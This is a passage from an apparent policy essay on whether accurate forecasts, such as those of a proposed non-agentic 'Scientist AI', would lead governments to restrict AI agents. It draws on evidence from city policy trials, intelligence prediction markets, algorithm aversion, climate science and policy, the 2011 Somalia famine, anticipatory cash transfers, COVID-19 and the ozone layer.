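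American cities often failed to adopt changes that their own trials had shown to work. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials in which 30 cities had tested small changes to letters and emails, for example to get residents to pay bills on time. The cities had helped design the changes, had cleared them politically in advance and had the results for their own residents. Two to six years later, they were using the tested version from 27 percent of the trials.

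| Trials | Share in which the city adopted the change |
|---|---|
| The change made results worse | 25% |
| It improved them, but not significantly | 25% |
| It improved them significantly | 30% |
| The city already sent a similar message before the trial | 67% |
| The city sent no such message before the trial | 12% |

Adoption rose somewhat with the size of the improvement, from 17 percent in the bottom third of trials to 38 percent in the top third, but with so few trials this could be chance. Whether the city already had a routine for sending the message mattered most. Adoption was 55 percentage points higher when it did, while academics and behavioural specialists had predicted a gap of 11. Cities with a routine only had to change the wording, whereas the others had to set up a new process and usually sent nothing. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would most help,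 they named priority from decision-makers as a key factor and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful.

A limit on AI agents would need inspectors, legal definitions and reporting rules, so it resembles the messages cities had never sent. On this evidence, a government would be more likely to act on a forecast if it could add the limit to something it already enforces, such as export controls on chips. In Brazil, the research session also seems to have had more effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, though other explanations are possible.

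Bad news can also reduce demand for evidence. When policymakers learned that a large field experiment had found a widely used programme ineffective, they lowered their opinion of the programme but also wanted fewer experiments. A government might react to a predictor's unwelcome forecasts by asking it fewer questions.

### Forecasts that American intelligence agencies paid for and hardly used

The United States has already tried to give its national security officials more accurate forecasts. In 2010 its intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Employees used points instead of money to trade shares in events, such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date, and the price of a share served as the event's probability. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. From 2010 to 2015 the agencies also funded a forecasting competition,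 the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained volunteers, put them in teams and gave more weight to the forecasts of the best ones, called superforecasters.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with the agencies' ordinary work. They posted 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports as questions on the market. The reports described likelihoods in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the probability each forecast implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth than these estimates, about the difference between forecasting 70 and 59 percent for an event that happened. Reading the reports did not, on average, make the five analysts' own forecasts more accurate.

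*Too soon to tell*, a reply published in 2019, argues that the comparison was unfair because people who choose to join a forecasting market may be better at forecasting than the average analyst. They also get clear feedback on their accuracy, while report writers often work to a policymaker's deadline with no chance to update. The reports' scores also depend on how the five readers interpreted vague language. Some claims about the Good Judgment Project are also overstated. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls it a common misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent, since that result was for the project's best method of combining forecasts. Still, the market at least provided an inexpensive and apparently accurate second opinion.

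Analysts cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports in total, and its funding ended in 2020. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the forecasting projects, from regional analysts to a national security adviser. None knew of any finished report that had used the competition's polls.

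| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

No agency had the job of getting the forecasts into reports. The office that took on the market handed it back to the research agency that had helped build it, whose leaders decided that running a permanent system was outside their mission. Analysts had little to gain from citing the market. Some may have feared that numerical forecasts would create a record of their mistakes, and the market gave a junior analyst's view the same standing as a senior one's. One interviewee thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another said that most high-stakes decisions do not depend on whether a chance is 20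 or 40 percent. Price's argument similarly implies that very different estimates of AI risk can justify the same decision.

These percentages are only a rough guide, because Samotin and colleagues found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects and inferred the obstacles from answers to a question about how to make future projects last. But if the percentages are even roughly right, Scientist AI's design addresses a minor obstacle. Its main attractions are honesty and explanations that outsiders can question, and few interviewees blamed a lack of transparency. Explanations might matter more once officials start reading the forecasts, because when asked what should accompany a probability in a report, most interviewees wanted to know how the system had produced it.

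The remedy they suggested most often was a senior sponsor who controls budgets and insists on seeing the forecasts. One of them thought that if a few forecasts appeared in the President's Daily Brief, other offices would start using them too. Sixty percent of them also favoured requiring analysts to cite the forecasts and explain any disagreement, though others warned that analysts would treat this as a formality. A predictor might therefore need the backing of a minister who already cares about AI risk to get its forecasts to ministers who don't.

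Many intelligence officials avoid numerical probabilities because they fear that decision-makers will think them more scientific than they are and act rashly. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 national security professionals and found the opposite. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who read the same judgments in words. For AI, numbers would favour restraint if officials regard building powerful agents as the risky action, but might lead them to delay a costly new restriction for further study if they regard the restriction as the risky action.

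### Advice from a machine

Officials would also know that the forecast came from a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

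This is a problem for a predictor that earns trust through a public record, because even a perfectly calibrated predictor will have visible misses. If it gives 90 percent to each of 20 independent events, the chance that at least one does not happen is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. An official who remembers the miss may forget that the predictor had given it a 10 percent chance.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. These participants had not watched the algorithm fail, so the result is compatible with evidence that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. But American national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, gave an algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which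 made their forecasts less accurate.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found no sign that 1,345 Dutch civil servants followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's. The Netherlands had just been through a scandal over an algorithm used to detect benefit fraud, which may have affected the result. On this evidence, officials would not automatically give a machine the extra credibility that the forecasting reply requires, so a predictor would have to earn it.

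### Persuasion and accuracy

Conversations with AI can change minds where a number in a report might not. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a language model. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect persisted two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of a sample of the model's claims as true. In this case, people with firm beliefs responded to accurate information and arguments that addressed their own reasons. This result fits Bengio's experience of persuading people through long individual conversations.

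Accuracy isn't necessary for persuasion, however. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims. Models became up to 51 percent more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27 percent more persuasive when instructed how to do it. But where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce accuracy. People responded to the amount of information and could seldom check it during a conversation.

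A developer who wanted governments to act on a predictor's warnings would be tempted to use such methods, but using them would remove the reason to believe the warnings. Training Scientist AI on whether ministers changed their minds would break the rule against rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. Suspicious officials or rival governments would then be right to treat its forecasts as lobbying.

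People could still improve how they present the AI's forecasts. The dots on the Paris charts are a fair example, because they can bring readers closer to a forecast whether it is alarming or reassuring. A developer could test a format on old questions with known answers and keep it only if it made readers' beliefs more accurate. Choosing a format because it produced the most votes for restriction would not meet that standard, even if every number in it were correct.

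### How a limit on AI agents differs from a reminder letter

A mayor who regrets sending reminder letters can stop the next month, but a country that gave up its lead in AI by limiting agents might not be able to regain it. A limit could also cost large companies billions, and none of the trials had an organised opponent with money to lose. In most of the trials, participants only answered questions. Those who did make decisions could often make them alone, whereas a restriction would have to get through ministries, a legislature and probably the courts.

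Higher stakes might make officials reason more carefully. The Danish councillors faced no consequences for answering as partisans, and might interpret real figures differently before a vote. But American intelligence agencies deal with war and nuclear weapons, and those stakes did not lead them to use their own prediction market.

Most of these experiments lacked a rival, which is a harder limitation to overcome. A town that sends reminder letters loses nothing if the next town doesn't, but a government in the two-state game would race if it expected its rival to, even if it believed the warning. A trial could test whether real officials reason this way by telling only some of them that their counterparts abroad had accepted the same forecast. Only the Paris experiment involved people bargaining on behalf of competing states, and Bosetti and colleagues did not test whether negotiators would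 have revised their views further if they had known that rival delegations believed the models.

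## Climate change: accurate forecasts and a partial response

Climate scientists have already done much of what the forecasting reply expects of a trusted predictor. They warned of a global danger decades ahead, most of their forecasts proved accurate, and nearly every government officially accepted their findings. Yet yearly greenhouse gas emissions are now more than 50 percent higher than in 1990. Climate change is therefore the main precedent against the reply, although governments have partly acted on the science.

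### The warnings

In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the atmosphere would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C, within a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy's climate board, wrote in the report's foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same best estimate, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

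In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99 percent confident the warming of the world was real. His team had projected future warming under three scenarios. Scenario A assumed fast growth in greenhouse gases, Scenario B slower growth and Scenario C drastic cuts. Because these forecasts were conditional, senators could compare the warming expected with and without cuts.

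The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Meteorological Organization set up the IPCC in the same year, and it published its first assessment in 1990. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, and in 2021 they approved the statement that human influence on the climate was "unequivocal". The findings are therefore common knowledge among governments. No forecaster of AI risk has comparable standing.

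### How accurate the forecasts were

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 or the end of the projection if that came sooner.

A projection can fail because the modellers misunderstood the climate or because they misjudged how much people would emit. Hausfather and colleagues therefore used two tests. The first compared projected and observed warming per decade. The second compared warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other human influences, measured in watts per square metre. They expressed this as

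implied transient climate response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of CO2. A projection passed if its difference from the observations could have been zero, given a 95 percent margin of error.

Ten of the 17 projections passed the first test and 14 passed the second. Of the seven that failed the first, four had too much warming and three had too little, so the scientists had not consistently exaggerated. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests. Critics had attacked three of the projections in particular for being too high:

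| Projection | How much faster forcing grew than in reality | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen's Scenario A | 97% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen's Scenario B | 27% | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 55% | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Scenario B, which Hansen's team considered the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54 percent. Most of the error came from overestimating future emissions, especially of methane and of the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The scenario's forcing was about 27 percent too high. Correcting for this leaves an overestimate of roughly 21 percent in the warming per unit of forcing, which is within the margin of error.

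These tests are fairly lenient, because a projection with a wide margin of error passes easily. The 17 projections are also not independent, since three came from a single model of Hansen's. But the 1970s models did well even though they were built when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so their makers could not simply have extended a trend.

The second test has no equivalent for AI. The climate responds to a tonne of CO2 in much the same way whatever governments decide, so researchers could also use what actually happened to test what the models implied about policies that governments didn't adopt. Nobody knows of a similarly stable relation between the capability of AI agents and the risk of losing control of them.

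The oil company Exxon (ExxonMobil since 1999) had equally good forecasts. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 papers by the company's scientists and found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. They applied the same two tests. Ten of the 16 matched observed warming over time, and 12 matched it per unit of forcing. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of a single graph. If each graph or table is counted once, ten of 12 matched on the first test and nine on the second. Depending on the test and the way of counting, between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate.

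On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, the same as academic and government models within the margin of error. This agreement shows what the company knew, but it does not independently confirm the science, because the scientists usually worked with outside academics and took four of the 16 projections from other people's research. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, but their analysis used public documents and Hausfather's method.

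### What governments did

In 1992 governments agreed on a framework convention that aimed to prevent dangerous climate change but did not require any country to cut its emissions by a set amount. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, but only for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it was leaving. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments got wider participation by giving up binding limits. Almost every country has a target, but each chooses its own and faces no penalty for missing it.

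Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which summarizes UNEP's latest assessment, puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, counting all greenhouse gases by their warming effect. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015, and by 0.8 percent a year after that. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

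UNEP compares the cuts that countries have pledged with the cuts needed to limit warming. All are relative to 2025:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts if countries keep all their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Cuts needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Cuts needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming will exceed 1.5°C, the Paris Agreement's more ambitious limit. On the best path still open, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C. Bringing it back down would then require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air, more than seven years of emissions at the present rate.

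The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. President Trump ordered another exit in January 2025, which took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from the IPCC and the 1992 convention. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) dates the exit from the convention to 2027. e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, a copy of an Inside Climate News article, reports that the US government asked UNEP to remove American data from its 2025 assessment and that UNEP refused.

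The IPCC has also become a place where governments obstruct policy. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree on when it should publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance* that the annual climate summit a month later ended with few meaningful commitments.

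Projected warming has still fallen. When states signed the Paris Agreement, the world was on course for about 4°C of warming, according to the newspaper Dawn. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) gives UNEP's current projections for 2100 as 2.8°C under existing policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. The fall to 2.8°C is 60 percent of the way from 4°C to 2°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered the projection under existing policies from 3.1°C a year earlier to 2.8°C, but about 0.1°C of that drop came from new methods of calculation.

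Clean energy explains much of the rest. Electricity from large new solar plants became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2023. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in global energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). LMU's *Global CO2 emissions reach record high in 2025* (2025) reports that 35 countries cut their fossil CO2 emissions over a decade while their economies grew, twice as many as in the decade before.

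The Global Carbon Project expects fossil CO2 emissions to fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, but this is weak evidence that policy is working. The estimate ranges from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes most of the expected fall to the Iran conflict, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and reduced oil use. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and fires, would still be a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

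Some states passed laws that bind their own governments. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 required an 80 percent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 Parliament raised the target to net zero, which means that removals must balance any remaining emissions. British emissions have since fallen to about half their 1990 level. The European Union has capped emissions from power stations and factories since 2005, and in 2021 it wrote a net zero target into law.

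The forecasts probably also helped make solar power cheap. From 2000 a German law guaranteed high prices to people who produced solar electricity, which created a market for panels. Manufacturers, increasingly Chinese ones, learned to make them cheaply to supply it. A few governments that took the warnings seriously therefore made it cheaper for all the others to act, including those that cared little about the climate. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without climate science, because governments also wanted secure energy supplies and new industries. But it suggests that forecasts can matter without convincing every state at once.

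### Whether a more trusted forecaster would have changed the outcome

A country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but shares the benefit with the whole world, so it gains by leaving the cuts to others. UNEP estimates that five years of global emissions at the current level raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. If a country that produces 1 percent of emissions stopped emitting for five years, it would therefore lower the peak by only about 0.001°C. Even China, which produces 32 percent of fossil emissions, would lower it by only about 0.03°C.

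This free-rider problem directly affected policy. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that would limit rich countries' emissions without committing developing countries to limits in the same period. Senators who accepted the science voted the same way as senators who doubted it. More trust in the forecasts would not have removed this obstacle, because accurate forecasts show that one country can achieve little by cutting its emissions alone.

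Cutting emissions also imposes visible costs immediately, while most of the benefits come decades later. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later. France abandoned a fuel tax increase in 2018 after weeks of protests.

Science can't settle how much those later benefits are worth today. If a government discounts the future at 3 percent a year, avoiding 100 dollars of damage in 50 years is worth about 23 dollars now. At 1 percent, it is worth about 61 dollars, so two governments that agree completely about the damage could disagree about whether to pay to prevent it.

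A better forecaster might have helped by predicting the cost of acting. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. Governments in the 1990s knew less about how cheap solar power could become than about the physics of warming. If they had known how far its price could fall, some might have subsidised it earlier.

Climate policy also imposes large losses on a few companies and states. If a law costs one company a billion dollars and gives each of 300 million people a benefit worth 10 dollars, the total benefit is three times the cost, but only the company has much reason to hire lobbyists. Oil-producing countries at the 2026 summit opposed plans for moving away from fossil fuels, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. A trusted forecast does not compensate these losers, and it may even show them earlier what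 they could lose, giving them more time to organise against the policy.

ExxonMobil's scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around the year 2000, give or take five years. But in 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. In a 2001 press release, the company said of a well-known graph of past temperatures, "The error bars are huge, yet some prefer to ignore them." Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change in 2013.

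A forecaster with a public record, whom anyone could question, would have made these claims harder to believe. A Scientist AI would therefore be better placed to reduce organised doubt than the other obstacles, though it would not remove it. The uncertainties Exxon exaggerated were partly real, and an honest predictor of AI catastrophe would have to report a much wider margin of error than climate scientists did. Exxon's managers also had accurate forecasts from their own staff, but the company still cast doubt on them in public.

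The campaign's effect on policy is unclear. Supran and colleagues document the gap between what the company knew and what it said, but do not measure the effect on voters or legislators. Emissions have also risen in many countries whose governments do not dispute the science, so doubt alone cannot explain why the response has been partial.

In the United States, opinion on climate change has come to depend heavily on party, but it did not always. In 1988, the Republican presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and as president he signed the 1992 convention. Since 2016, US membership of the Paris Agreement has changed with the president's party, although the IPCC's conclusions have only become firmer. Britain may be moving in the same direction. The Conservative Party supported the 2008 Act and adopted the net zero target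 while in government, but promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act.

More knowledge does not reliably reduce this division. In a 2012 *Nature Climate Change* survey of about 1,500 Americans, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that the people who knew most about science and were best with numbers were the most divided about climate risk. Similarly, extra figures mainly helped the Danish councillors when the figures already suited their politics. Even if both parties trusted a predictor at first, that trust might not last. The IPCC began with support from both parties in the United States but lost much of it once its findings implied costly policies.

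### How AI agents differ from greenhouse gases

Two differences between climate change and AI risk favour the view that trustworthy forecasts could persuade governments to restrict AI agents. Climate change does most harm to poor countries and people not yet born, who have little influence over the largest emitters. If humans lost control of AI agents, the ministers who had permitted them would be among the victims, and the disaster might come within years. A minister who believed such a forecast would therefore have a personal reason to act, and would not have to weigh voters' present losses against benefits 50 years away.

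The same speed leaves less time to respond. Thirteen years passed between the Charney report and the first climate treaty, and 36 between the report and the Paris Agreement. During those decades, climate scientists showed that their forecasts were coming true, and engineers made clean energy cheap. If dangerous agents are only a few years away, a predictor would have to win trust and governments would have to agree on inspections much faster than climate scientists won trust and governments agreed on climate treaties.

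Restricting AI agents would at first require agreement among far fewer actors than cutting greenhouse gas emissions does. Every economy emits greenhouse gases, and even the G20 countries, excluding the African Union, produce only 76 percent of them. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI, and they depend on a small number of chip manufacturers. States would also have less incentive to free ride, because restraint by one leading state would noticeably reduce the danger, whereas a typical country's emissions barely affect the climate. This advantage will shrink as more states and companies become able to build dangerous agents.

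A country that leaves a climate agreement does limited damage. According to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, the US withdrawal and the policies that came with it add about 0.1°C of warming, and other countries can keep cutting their emissions. But if the United States or China left an agreement to restrict AI agents, the other would probably resume building them, and the agreement would end.

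Partial success also helps less with AI than with climate change. Each tonne of CO2 avoided reduces warming slightly, so even weak policies in some countries do some good. But a single unrestricted AI developer could still cause the whole disaster. If states responded to AI as they have to climate change, the result might be much worse than the fall from 4 to 2.8°C suggests.

Restricting AI agents is easier than ending fossil fuel use in one respect and harder in another. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, so ending their use means replacing power stations, vehicles and heating systems that people rely on. Most of the economy can still function without agents more capable than today's, and a ban on building them would mainly take away gains that people have not yet received. The ban would be easier still if it came before businesses depended on those agents. But a lead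 in AI might give a country a decisive military advantage, whereas burning more coal gives it little power over its rivals. A government can therefore tolerate a neighbour that cheats on a climate target more easily than one that secretly builds powerful agents.

Solar power reduced the need for sacrifice because electricity is equally useful whatever its source. The ozone treaty likewise became easier to accept once manufacturers had substitutes for the banned chemicals. A non-agentic predictor is a less complete substitute for an agent. It could replace agents for some uses, such as scientific advice, but a company would still want an agent to run its accounts or write and test software. Bengio hopes to use the predictor to build safe agents, which would fill this gap if they worked well enough to compete. Governments could then restrict dangerous agents without giving up most of the benefits,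 as they can now replace coal without giving up electricity. Climate policy suggests that such a substitute could do more to make a restriction acceptable than a more accurate forecast of the danger.

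## Other scientific warnings: famine, pandemic, ozone and mirror life

Climate change may be too hard a test of whether governments act on forecasts, because cutting emissions is expensive and almost every country has to take part. Other warnings were about disasters that were only months away and cheap to prevent, or products that only a few companies made, and one was about organisms that nobody has created yet.

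### Famine in Somalia, 2011

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) is an American-funded service that forecasts hunger from rainfall, harvests and food prices. According to PRI's *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people* (2016), it issued 16 successive warnings about Somalia in the 11 months before the United Nations declared a famine on 20 July 2011. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) recounts that in March 2011, FEWS NET and a UN food security unit specifically warned that famine was possible in parts of the south if the spring rains failed, which they did.

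A study summarised in ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)* estimates that the emergency killed 258,000 people, 133,000 of them children under five. Deaths began to rise in late 2010, well before agencies mobilised relief. They peaked at about 30,000 a month between May and August 2011, according to FEWS NET (2013). At that rate, roughly 80,000 people died between the start of May and the famine declaration in July.

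Acting would have cost donors little. The UN appealed for about 1 billion dollars for Somalia for all of 2011, but most of the money arrived only after the famine declaration. The charities Oxfam and Save the Children concluded that the early warning systems had worked but that a "culture of risk aversion" had delayed the response by months, according to Mongabay's *Suffering without witnesses* (2013).

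A simple calculation shows how this kind of caution works. Suppose an official suffers a penalty F for paying for a disaster that never comes and a penalty M for responding late to one that does. If the probability of disaster is p, acting early is better for the official only when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If a false alarm does three times as much damage to a career as a late response, the official will wait until the probability exceeds 75 percent, when people may already be dying. A more accurate forecaster might reach 75 percent sooner, but would not change the official's threshold.

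Besides caution, aid faced practical and legal obstacles. The UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, Philippe Lazzarini, admitted in UN News (2013) that the warnings had not led to enough early action, but also stressed that people in the worst affected areas were hard to reach. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled most of the south and had forced out the World Food Programme (WFP). Agencies also feared prosecution under American counter-terrorism law if their aid reached the group. Donors who fully believed the forecast would still have faced both problems.

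In early 2017, with these deaths still a recent memory, donors responded much sooner to a similar warning, and Somalia avoided famine.

### Money that a forecast releases

The delay in Somalia encouraged humanitarian agencies to decide how to respond to a forecast before it arrives. Under this approach, called anticipatory action, an agency and its donors agree on a threshold, a plan and a sum of money. If a forecast later crosses the threshold, the agency gets the money without making a new appeal.

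The UN tried this at scale in Bangladesh in July 2020, using forecasts of the Jamuna River's flow. Center for Global Development researchers describe a two-stage trigger. The agencies began preparing ten days before a predicted one-in-five-year flood, and a UN emergency fund released the cash five days before the flood. WFP then sent 4,500 taka (about $53, or two weeks of food spending) to the mobile phones of more than 23,000 very poor households. The money reached people 100 days earlier than aid had in the 2019 floods, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*.

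Pople, Dercon and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, found that the payments helped households avoid costly borrowing. Three months later, adults in those households were 7 percent more likely to be eating better, and children 4 percent. Households that received the money earlier benefited more, although every payment came before traditional aid would have arrived. These are modest effects, but they came from a single small payment. The evaluation was not a randomised trial, so other differences between households could explain part of the result. A separate study of Red Crescent payments in Bangladesh in 2020 also found several benefits, according to Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods?*

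The UN fund has since committed 140 million dollars to anticipatory action against various disasters, and agencies have set up schemes in dozens of countries, but most disaster aid still arrives after the damage. The forecasts also depend on politics, as in January 2025, when the US government's freeze on foreign aid took FEWS NET offline for months.

With an automatic trigger, no official has to take the blame for a false alarm, so the agency can set the threshold by comparing costs and benefits. If a 53-dollar payment prevents a hypothetical 150 dollars of harm when a flood comes, paying is worthwhile once the probability of a flood exceeds 53/150, or about 35 percent. The cautious official in the earlier example would have waited for 75 percent.

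A badly chosen trigger can delay the response. In 2017 the World Bank launched a pandemic insurance scheme that would pay poor countries only after an outbreak had lasted 12 weeks, killed a certain number of people and spread across borders. It paid nothing for the large Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, because too few people died in other countries. For COVID-19 it allocated about $196 million in late April 2020, when the virus had already spread almost everywhere. Its payments depended on deaths, whereas the Bangladesh scheme used a forecast.

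Some AI companies have made similar if-then commitments. A law that automatically restricted AI agents when a forecast crossed a threshold would have to use the probability of catastrophe if the agents were not restricted, because the law itself would change the overall probability. Developers near the threshold would also have a reason to hide what their systems can do.

The Bangladesh trigger also released money that donors had already set aside, and it harmed nobody's business. If a law could stop a profitable industry at a future date, the industry would have until then to get it repealed. Hydrologists can also check a flood trigger against decades of river records, and no such record exists for AI catastrophe.

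### COVID-19

Epidemiologists and official panels warned for years that a severe pandemic would come, though they could not say when. In 2016 an international commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine proposed spending an extra 4.5 billion dollars a year on preparation, about 65 cents per person. It estimated the average annual cost of pandemics at more than 60 billion dollars. In September 2019 a board set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill tens of millions of people, and that the world was not prepared. Governments had run exercises, including one in Britain in 2016, that exposed the same lack of preparation, but they invested little.

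The International Monetary Fund later estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy 13.8 trillion dollars by the end of 2024. That sum would have paid for the commission's programme for about 3,000 years. Better preparation would have been worthwhile even if it had prevented only a small part of this loss.

China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. Britain did not order people to stay at home until 23 March. If infections double every three days, a one-week delay multiplies them by about five. A British public inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month" in its November 2025 report. The inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, almost half the deaths in the first wave.

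In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, the political scientist Christoph Meyer (2020) examines why early warnings about COVID-19 had so little effect. He explains that leaders compare a new threat with ones they remember. European officials had planned for influenza, and many remembered critics accusing Britain of overreacting to the mild swine flu of 2009. Many Asian leaders remembered more dangerous viruses. In the United States, some officials discounted warnings because they suspected political bias about China. Some British scientists thought afterwards that they had not spoken forcefully enough.

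On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published forecasts for several policies. It expected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, and about 250,000 under the milder measures then in favour. Meyer thinks the report was influential partly because it compared the options that ministers were considering. This is good evidence that conditional forecasts are useful, but the report was not the only influence on ministers, who had also spent the previous weeks watching hospitals in northern Italy fill with dying patients.

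By early April 2020, governments had asked or ordered more than half the world's people to stay at home. So governments can impose very costly restrictions within weeks, over the objections of powerful industries, once they can see the harm. This may not help with AI, because people who have lost control of powerful agents may be unable to impose any restrictions.

The shock of the pandemic also wore off. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the rules for sharing virus samples to later negotiations. Funding for pandemic preparation was under severe strain when a global health security conference met in June 2026, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks.

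### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light:

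Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and scientists kept changing their estimates of how much would eventually disappear if emissions continued. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the loss at about 7 percent in 1976, 16 percent in 1979 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, but for the next decade it argued that the evidence was not good enough.

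The first restrictions covered products that had easy substitutes for CFCs. Spray cans could use other gases or a simple pump, and many Americans had stopped buying CFC sprays before the United States banned most of them in 1978. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no easy substitute. DuPont scaled back its search for one around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, so it could expect to sell those too.

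In March 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them to research but not to cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

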